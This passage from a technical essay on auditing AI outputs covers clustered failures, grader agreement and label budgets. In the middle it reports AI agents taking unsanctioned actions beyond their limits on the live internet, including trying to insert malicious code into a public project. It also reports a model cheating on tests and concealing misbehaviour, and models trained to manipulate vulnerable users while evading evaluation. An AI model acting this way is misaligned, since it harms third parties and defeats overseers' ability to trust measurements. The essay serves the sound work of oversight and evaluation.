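Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, repeated part of the test with six other models. They used the original 60 cases without the 16 variants. On the same four emergency cases, the models recommended too little urgency in 8 of 48 responses. All eight concerned the asthma patient described by symptoms alone, for whom the models failed in 8 of 12 responses. The cluster was therefore not unique to ChatGPT Health, but its size depended heavily on how the models had to answer:

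| Question and answer format | Accuracy on all 60 cases | Too little urgency on the four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Message in a patient's words, answer as a letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Message in a patient's words, free-text answer | 78.7% | 50% |

The format changed overall accuracy by less than six points but tripled the emergency error rate. Every free-text answer counted as an error recommended same-day care, which was one level below an emergency in the scoring. The format had the opposite effect in a separate asthma test that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote. Three models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of responses when they had to choose a letter and in 100% when they could write freely.

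Errors cluster less strongly in a broader question set. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested three models in July 2026 on 150 questions about respiratory health, 50 each at low, moderate and high risk. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported rates, and the final column assumes that only 1% of questions are high-risk.

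| Model | Too little urgency, all 150 questions | 50 high-risk questions | Other 100 questions | Average if 1% were high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% | 3% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% | 6% | 6.1% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% | 9% | 9.1% |

Each model recommended too little urgency roughly two and a half times as often on high-risk questions as on other questions, far below policy B's ratio of about 50. Part of the difference between the two groups of questions arises because no answer can recommend too little urgency when home care is correct. The samples are also small. ChatGPT-5.5 made four such errors on high-risk questions and three on the others, so chance could explain its difference.

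Errors also vary by language and type of harm. Government AI institutes from several countries tested two open-weight models in ten languages, with about 700 prompts in each. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human annotators found safeguards slightly weaker in most other languages than in English, with acceptable-response rates within about 10% to 15% of the English results. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around them, and strongest against requests to violate intellectual property. The tests mostly used a single run per language and few annotators, so they are better evidence for the general pattern than for an exact ranking of languages.

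### Why test rates are not deployment rates

Xiao and colleagues chose equal numbers of questions at each risk level, and they say their set does not represent the questions patients ask. They report rates for each risk level, so a company that knew its own mix of questions could reweight the rates to match it, as in the table's last column.

Some tests cover only unusual conditions and give no failure rate for ordinary use. One example is the *Incident Report* published in August 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The report covers 122 runs in which AI agents based on seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project,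 but a human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused harm.

The actions clustered by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. The actions also clustered within runs, since most belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs would therefore treat connected steps as separate failures. The runs were not fully independent either, because some agents used accounts and material that earlier agents had left.

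The rate of 10 in 122 comes from runs in which AISI wanted to measure the models' maximum capability, so it allowed open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits. The public uses the models under different conditions, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Reweighting the 122 runs cannot provide that estimate, because they do not include ordinary use.

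### Where automatic graders disagree with people

Researchers usually measure a grader's agreement with people by Cohen's κ, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a language model and human annotators labelled responses as safe or unsafe, and κ between them was 0.838 for Hindi, 0.844 for Bengali and 0.806 for Marathi. *IndicSafe* (2026) used GPT-4o to judge 60,000 responses in a test of South Asian languages and checked a 5% sample, drawn across languages and harm categories, against labels from bilingual annotators. The κ between GPT-4o and the annotators was about 0.64. GPT-4o had to choose among four labels instead of two, so the lower κ does not necessarily mean it was a worse grader.

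A grader can have similar values of κ in two languages and still need a different correction in each. Suppose people find 20 unsafe responses among 100 in each language. In the first, the grader misses five of them and makes no false flags, which gives a κ of 0.83. In the second, it catches all 20 but wrongly flags five safe responses, which gives a κ of 0.86. The rectifier should be +5 points in the first language and −5 in the second, so a single rectifier averaged over both would be wrong for each.

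A grader can also have a high overall κ and still fail completely in a small slice. In the example of policies A and B, the grader and the auditors agree on 99% of conversations. Chance alone would produce 95.1% agreement, so κ is 0.80 for both policies, about the same as for Marathi in *IndicSafeEval*. Yet for policy B, the grader disagrees with the auditors on every high-stakes prompt. Evaluators therefore need to measure the grader's misses and false flags separately for each slice. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, has a related checklist item on whether researchers had people evaluate at least some of the data in each language.

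Graders also do worse on ambiguous answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had two language models convert free-text medical advice into one of four urgency levels. The two disagreed on 11.5% of the answers. The team then gave a physician 24 answers, deliberately including many difficult ones. The two graders agreed on 13 of these, and the physician's label matched both graders on only 4 of 23. The figures from this smaller sample do not estimate the graders' overall error rate, because the team selected answers on which the graders were likely to disagree.

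In a follow-up, the physician judged only what 15 disputed answers had literally recommended, and the label matched at least one grader every time. The remaining disagreement was mostly about how urgent the patient's condition was, rather than what the answers said. A company that scores medical advice would therefore need to define an error before measuring how often the grader misses one.

Human labels can have clustered errors as well. A radiologist later reviewed the bone X-ray collection that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, and found that 92% of images with fractures had originally been labelled "abnormal", but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease had. If a company used such labels as its human audit, even a separate rectifier for each slice would correct towards the wrong value.

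### Do the two kinds of error coincide?

Measuring the overlap directly would require human labels and automatic grades for the same outputs, with the grader's misses counted separately in high-stakes and ordinary cases. No such count appears to have been published for a deployed language model. The available evidence comes from other signals and from tests where researchers reviewed suspicious successes.

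Some methods use a model's stated confidence to reduce noise or to decide where to collect labels. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 written cases. The chatbots recommended too little urgency for emergencies 23 times, each time with high confidence. An evaluator who checked only low-confidence answers would have missed all 23 errors.

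But the chatbots gave high confidence ratings in 95.6% of all rated answers. If confidence were unrelated to error, there would still be about a 36% chance that all 23 errors had high ratings. The result therefore does not show that the chatbots were especially confident when they were wrong.

In their multilingual test, Vij and colleagues found that models sometimes began with a warning and then gave partial or suggestive harmful instructions. This happened in five languages, including Malay and Telugu. The institutes also concluded that an automatic judge still needs human oversight, especially for subtle harms and responses with mixed signals. The judge's mistakes may therefore coincide with the models' failures on such responses, though this is weaker evidence than a count of the failures the judge missed.

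The clearest overlap comes from software tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. In some attempts, the model improved its result by exploiting faults in the test or using strategies that the task prohibited. METR calls this cheating, and it detected more of it than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depends on how one scores these attempts:

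| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The standard method's interval excludes both of the other estimates because it does not include uncertainty about how to score the attempts. A prediction-powered interval likewise does not include uncertainty about how the auditors should define an error.

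The disputed attempts were concentrated in certain tasks. Leaving them out removed all the data for several informative long tasks, so every attempt at those tasks must have involved cheating. Failures, as METR defines them, therefore clustered where a less careful scorer would count successes. This clustering also explains why one class of attempts could change the result so much. If people dispute the labels of 2% of outputs, an average error rate can move by at most 2 percentage points, but a time horizon has no such limit because it depends heavily on results for long tasks.

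### Accident, optimisation and intent

Most of the clusters described so far have ordinary explanations. The pneumothorax model relied on chest drains because they were common among patients with the condition. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health may have seen too few of the least and most urgent cases in training. If failures cluster by accident, the grader may not share the model's weakness and can then still detect them.

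Training a model to raise its automatic score makes overlap more likely, because the score penalises only the failures that the grader catches. Suppose a policy initially fails on 10% of prompts of every kind. The grader catches 90% of the failures on ordinary prompts and none on the 1% of prompts that are high-stakes. If training removes exactly the failures that the grader catches, the results are:

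| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on ordinary prompts | 10% | 1% |
| Error rate on high-stakes prompts | 10% | 10% |
| Average error rate | 10% | 1.09% |
| Share of outputs the grader flags | 8.9% | 0% |

In this example, training creates no new failures, and the average improves. But the high-stakes error rate is now ten times the rate elsewhere, and the automatic grades are perfect in every slice. With a fresh human audit, PPI would still estimate the average correctly. If the grader had a weakness, such as a preference for confident wording, that was the same on all prompts, the remaining failures would be spread out instead.

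*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports a training experiment in which harm was concentrated on a subgroup of users. Language models were trained to get positive feedback from simulated users, a few of whom were "gameable", meaning that the model could obtain their approval through harmful behaviour. As the training reward rose, models could learn to recognise these users and behave harmfully only towards them, even when they were a very small minority. The paper warns that standard evaluations may not detect this.

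The grader in this experiment was user feedback, and it was wrong for the same users whom the model harmed. The experiment shows that optimisation can produce a policy with both of B's properties. It does not show how common such policies are, since the users and their feedback were simulated. PPI usually uses an automatic grader rather than user feedback, and there is still no direct evidence on whether training against an automatic grader moves failures into high-stakes slices.

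METR's results do not settle this either, because METR measured how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, not whether training against a scorer caused the cheating. METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect the rate.

Evidence of intent would have to show, beyond clustered failures, that a model knew which cases were high-stakes and chose to fail there while keeping its average error rate low. None of the measurements above shows this. AISI attributes the unsanctioned actions in its test mainly to agents pursuing their assigned task, and it cannot yet say when they understood that their actions affected the real world. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour, but concealment alone does not show that a model chose its failures by their severity. METR also warns that if visible misconduct falls sharply in future models, they may have learned to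 avoid detection.

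## Audit designs that put labels where failure costs most

Human labels from the high-stakes slice can reveal failures that cluster there, whether by accident or by design. With a fixed budget, the company has to decide how much precision on the average error rate to give up for more labels from that slice.

### How many labels a slice needs

Suppose people label n random outputs from a slice and find no failures. If the true error rate were r, this would happen with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The company can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r once

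$$(1-r)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}$$

Supporting an error rate below 1% takes 299 labels with no errors, and supporting a rate below 5% takes 59. Financial auditing has a similar figure. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), gives an example in which 60 items without a deviation are adequate support for a rate below 5%. The PCAOB regulates auditors of companies listed in the United States.

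One failure among the labels raises the number needed to meet the 1% limit from 299 to 473. A good policy can also miss the target by chance. If it fails on one high-stakes prompt in 1,000, it has only a 74% chance of having no failures among 299 labels.

A random audit of all conversations would need about 29,900 labels to include 299 from a slice that makes up 1% of them. Sampling directly from the slice takes 299. If the claim concerns only the 1,000 high-stakes conversations already in the company's logs, 258 labels are enough, because the sample is then about a quarter of the group. The company could also label all 1,000. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they judge that accepting any sampling risk is not justified.

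Detecting a breakdown takes far fewer labels than ruling one out. In the audit of 500 conversations, five failures in five high-stakes cases put the exact 95% lower limit on the failure rate for such cases at 48%, which is enough to reveal policy B's breakdown. But if high-stakes cases made up only 0.1% of conversations, 61% of such audits would include none. The company would need about 3,000 random labels for a 95% chance of including at least one.

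With 20 slices, a Bonferroni correction allows each slice a 0.25% chance of error instead of 5%. Each slice then needs 597 clean labels, or 11,940 in total. The company can report on every slice separately, with 95% confidence that all its statements are correct.

A narrower claim needs fewer labels. If the company will claim only that all 20 slices have error rates below 1%, and only when all 20 samples contain no errors, 299 labels per slice are enough. Any slice with an error rate of 1% or more would produce an error-free sample at most 5% of the time, so the company would make the joint claim falsely at most 5% of the time. That limit no longer holds if the company reports just the slices that passed when others fail. If all 20 had error rates of exactly 1%, at least one would pass in about 64% of audits.

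### When the interval has almost no width

The usual PPI interval can be misleadingly narrow in a small slice because the few labelled outputs may not reveal the grader's errors. If the grader agrees with the auditors on every labelled output, the rectifier and its estimated variance are both zero, and the interval reflects only the sampling error in the automatic grades.

Under policy A, the grader misses errors in 1% of high-stakes outputs, so 95% of five-output samples contain no missed error. Plain PPI then reports the slice's automatic average, about 2.0% ± 0.9, which excludes the true rate of 3%. If the estimate covers only the 1,000 logged conversations, the grades are a complete count with no sampling error, so the interval has zero width. PPI++ does no better, since it sets the weight on the grades to zero and returns 0% ± 0 when the five labeled outputs contain no errors and no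 flags.

GLIDE's *Estimators*, a guide to the methods in the GLIDE Python library, recommends at least about 100 labels for the normal approximation, and a few large strata instead of many small ones. The library's bootstrap method for small samples cannot help here, because every resample of five identical differences has the same average.

An exact bound accounts for mistakes that the labeled sample could have missed. The error rate in a slice is at most the share of outputs that the grader flags plus the share with errors it misses. The company knows from its logs that the flagged share is 2%. If five labels reveal no missed errors, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on the missed share is 45%, so the slice's error rate could be as high as 47%. With 299 labels and no missed errors, the limit on the slice's error rate falls to 3%. Automatic grades therefore do not reduce the 299 labels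 needed to certify a slice below 1%, since the company still has to show that fewer than 1% of outputs have errors the grader misses.

Like the usual interval, the exact bound assumes that the human labels are correct. An auditor can examine a document and still overlook a misstatement in it. The PCAOB calls this a form of nonsampling risk, which remains even if the auditor examines every item. If the company's auditors overlook one failure in five, 299 labels that show no failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of 1.25% rather than 1%.

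The exact limit requires a sample size fixed in advance. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, construct intervals that stay valid no matter when the auditor stops sampling. For each possible error rate, the auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and places bets that would be fair if that rate were true. For the true rate, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the auditor can reject any rate for which the wealth reaches 20.

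Suppose an auditor tests a slice against a failure rate of 1%. Staking all the wealth on each label being clean multiplies it by 1/0.99 per clean label, so it reaches 20 after 299 clean labels, but a single failure loses everything. An auditor who stakes half the wealth each time needs 595 clean labels, but can still reach 20 after one failure, with 734 labels in total. Bad slices take far fewer labels to detect. Against a rate of 10%, staking everything on failure multiplies the wealth by ten for each failure, so with policy B it would exceed the threshold of 20 after two labels.

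### Monetary-unit sampling

Financial auditors have long dealt with populations in which a few items carry most of the possible loss. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022), issued by the Irish Auditing and Accounting Supervisory Authority, describes how an auditor can stratify items by monetary value and examine more of the large ones. The results from a stratum support conclusions about that stratum only. In the standard's example, 20% of the items make up 90% of an account's value, and the auditor reaches a conclusion on that 90% separately from the rest.

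The other response is monetary-unit sampling, in which the auditor selects individual euros and examines the invoices or balances that contain them. If the auditor selects every 10,000th euro from a random start, an invoice for €10,000 or more is certain to be examined, while one for €100 has a 1% chance.

The company can do the same with severity in place of money. If it assigns a severity of 100 to each of the 1,000 high-stakes conversations and 1 to each of the other 99,000, the total is 199,000 units, just over half of them in high-stakes conversations. If the company draws 500 units at random, about 251 will fall on high-stakes conversations, compared with about five in a simple random audit.

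Such an audit over-represents the slice, so the estimate has to correct for the selection. Inverse-probability weighting does this by dividing each audited value by its chance π of selection. A case with a 1% chance of selection counts for 100 cases. For the expected cost per prompt, E[sY], the prediction-powered estimate becomes

$$\hat\theta_s=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i f_i+\frac1N\sum_{i\ \text{audited}}\frac{s_i\,(Y_i-f_i)}{\pi_i}$$

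If every prompt has a severity of 1 and the same chance of selection, this is plain PPI. If the selection chance is proportional to severity, the ratio s/π is the same for every conversation, so the second term is the average severity, 1.99, times the average difference between human label and grade in the audit.

With 500 labels chosen this way, the estimated expected cost is about 1.02 ± 0.09 for policy B and about 0.06 ± 0.02 for policy A. A simple random audit would give ± 0.87 for policy B. The company can distinguish the two policies by expected cost alone, without a separate interval for the slice.

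Shekhar and colleagues study the same target in accounting terms, as the fraction of total monetary value that is misstated. They sample transactions either by value alone or by value and an AI system's prediction of the misstatement. They also use the predictions to narrow the interval, as PPI does, and their method learns to ignore predictions unrelated to the true errors. In their simulations, both sampling rules noticeably improved on uniform sampling.

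The normal approximation can still be unreliable when selection is weighted. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) notes that most items in financial and election audits have little or no error, while a few may have large errors. Formulas that assume a standard distribution, such as the normal, can then be far off. Finite-sample intervals are therefore as useful here as they are for a single slice.

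Choosing the severities is harder, because the company has to judge how bad a failure would be, whereas an accountant can read an invoice's value from the ledger. With a budget of 1,000 labels, the high-stakes slice would get about 92 labels if its prompts were given a severity of 10, about 503 at a severity of 100, and about 910 at a severity of 1,000.

### Active inference follows the grader's doubts

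Another group of methods chooses labels by how uncertain the automatic grades are. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use the estimator above with a severity of 1 for every case and let the selection probability vary with the input. They show that the variance of the average is lowest when

$$\pi(x)\ \propto\ \sqrt{E\big[(Y-f)^2\mid X=x\big]}$$

The evaluator should therefore label most often where the grader makes the largest errors. For policy B, the ideal rule would use every label on high-stakes conversations, because the grader is wrong on all of them and right everywhere else. The stratified allocation instead gives those conversations no labels, because the grader's error on them is constant.

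Evaluators don't know these errors before the audit, so they predict them or, as in StratPPI's heuristic, use the grader's stated uncertainty. Suppose the grader is 99% sure of each grade on ordinary prompts and 99.9% sure on high-stakes ones. The high-stakes slice would then receive on average one of 1,000 labels, compared with ten under uniform sampling.

The estimate of the average would still be unbiased but much noisier, with a standard error of 1.0 percentage points, compared with 0.3 under uniform sampling. About 36% of audits would include no labeled high-stakes conversations, and their estimates of policy B's average error rate would be near 2%. In the other audits, each high-stakes failure found would add about one percentage point to the estimate.

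Zrnic and Candès mix the active rule with uniform sampling to guard against this instability. An equal mix would give the slice between five and six labels and reduce the standard error to about 0.4 points. The gains can be large when the uncertainty scores are good, and Zrnic and Candès report that active inference can save over 80% of the labels that classical methods need.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mixture from data. They first collect a batch of labels, which counts towards the budget, and use it to estimate how the grader's error varies. They then compute each mixture's variance under the worst plausible mistake in those estimates and pick the mixture with the lowest variance. If the error estimates are good enough, the large-sample variance is no higher than with either pure rule.

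Li and colleagues ran three tests on labelled text, using GPT-4o's annotations and stated confidence. The ordinary active method often gave wide intervals because GPT-4o was overconfident, but the robust version was essentially never worse than uniform or active sampling. A simpler method, proportional sampling within score bins, may still beat the robust version. When Liu and colleagues adapted the robust method to the AttributedQA data, it had a lower error than uniform sampling within the same procedure for 18 of 19 systems, but a lower error than proportional sampling for only four.

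This protection applies to the overall average. If the first batch contained 200 random conversations, about two would be high-stakes, too few to learn much about the grader's errors on such conversations. If the method switched entirely to uniform sampling, the high-stakes slice would still receive only ten of 1,000 labels.

An audit can account for stakes through the quantity it estimates. For regression coefficients, the optimal rule of Zrnic and Candès multiplies the expected error by each case's influence on the coefficient. For expected cost, the same derivation multiplies the expected error by the case's severity. But this rule can still assign too few labels to high-stakes cases if the grader is overconfident about them. With the grader's stated uncertainty from the example and a severity of 100, the slice would receive about 92 of 1,000 labels, compared with 503 under sampling by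 severity alone. When the purpose is to check whether the grader is wrong about high-stakes cases, the company should not use the grader's own confidence to set how many of them people review.

### Three designs on a budget of 1,000 labels

Suppose the company has 1,000 labels and compares a proportional audit, the variance-optimal allocation, and a design that reserves at least 299 labels for the high-stakes slice. The policy fails on one high-stakes prompt in 1,000, and the grader misses those failures. On ordinary prompts, the grader flags 2% of outputs and misses errors in another 1%. Every design weights the two strata by their share of prompts. The table also includes sampling by severity and gives exact one-sided 95% confidence limits for the high-stakes slice.

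| Design | Labels in the slice | Labels elsewhere | Upper limit for the slice if no label is a failure | Lower limit if every label is a failure | Margin on the average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10 | 990 | 26% | 74% | ±0.62 points |
| Variance-optimal | 3 | 997 | 63% | 37% | ±0.62 points |
| Minimum quota | 299 | 701 | 1.0% | 99% | ±0.73 points |
| By severity (100 to 1) | 503 | 497 | 0.6% | 99% | ±0.87 points |

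All four designs could expose policy B, but only the last two can certify that the slice's error rate is below 1%. The quota widens the margin of error on the average by 18%, as much as losing about 290 of the 1,000 labels would. The variance-optimal design provides weaker evidence about the slice and makes the estimate of the average almost no more precise.

Putting only three labels in the slice can even widen the margin on the average if the company has guessed wrong about the slice. Suppose the policy fails on half of the high-stakes prompts, but the company planned for failures on one in 1,000. The margin on the average is then about ±0.84 points with three labels in the slice, ±0.69 with proportional sampling and ±0.74 with the quota. The quota limits how much the margin on the average widens when the slice fails more often than planned, and it also supports a claim about the slice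 itself.

The weights are essential because an unweighted average of the company's 1,000 pooled labels under the quota design would make policy B's error rate appear to be 31%.

Quotas for several slices can exhaust the budget. Three slices of 1% each would take 897 labels, leaving 103 for the other 97% of prompts and widening the margin on the average to about ±1.9 points. The normal approximation would also be doubtful with only 103 labels. If the company accepts a limit of 5% per slice, ten slices take 590 labels and the margin is about ±0.87 points. These counts allow a separate 95% claim for each slice, but making all the claims hold jointly would require more labels.

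### Stakes that nobody has recorded

All of these designs except uncertainty sampling need someone to mark which conversations are high-stakes first. This is usually easier than judging errors, because it depends mainly on the prompt, and a classifier could screen all 100,000 conversations. But the certificate then covers only the prompts that the classifier recognises as high-stakes. If the classifier misses one high-stakes conversation in five, 200 remain among the ordinary conversations. Under policy B all 200 would be failures, and a sample of 701 ordinary conversations would include none of them about 24% of the time.

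Accountants face a similar problem when a business fails to record transactions. The PCAOB points out that sampling recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones, so the auditor has to sample from a source that includes them, such as shipping documents for missing sales. The company can likewise ask its auditors to note whether each ordinary conversation they label is high-stakes. If they find no high-stakes case among 701, the share of such cases in the ordinary stratum is below 0.43% with 95% confidence. That still allows about 420 unrecognised high-stakes conversations, compared with the 1,000 in the slice.

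Setting quotas for some slices makes it harder to find a slice that nobody thought of. Suppose an unnamed slice contains 0.1% of prompts. A random audit of 1,000 conversations has a 63% chance of including at least one of those prompts. Reserving 299 labels for the high-stakes slice lowers the chance to 51%, and sampling by severity lowers it to about 40%. Some of the budget therefore has to go to random sampling of everything else. IAASA requires that every item in the population have a chance of selection.

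If labeling a random sample turns up a strange failure, the auditor should investigate further. According to IAASA, when errors share a feature, such as a location or type of transaction, the auditor may identify all items with that feature and extend the audit to them. The auditor may treat an error as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, and only after further work shows with a high degree of certainty that it does not represent the rest. If the company found a single dangerous answer about insulin pumps, it would have reason to find every conversation on that subject and label a fresh sample of them. That sample would support an exact limit on the error rate of a slice that was not on the original list.
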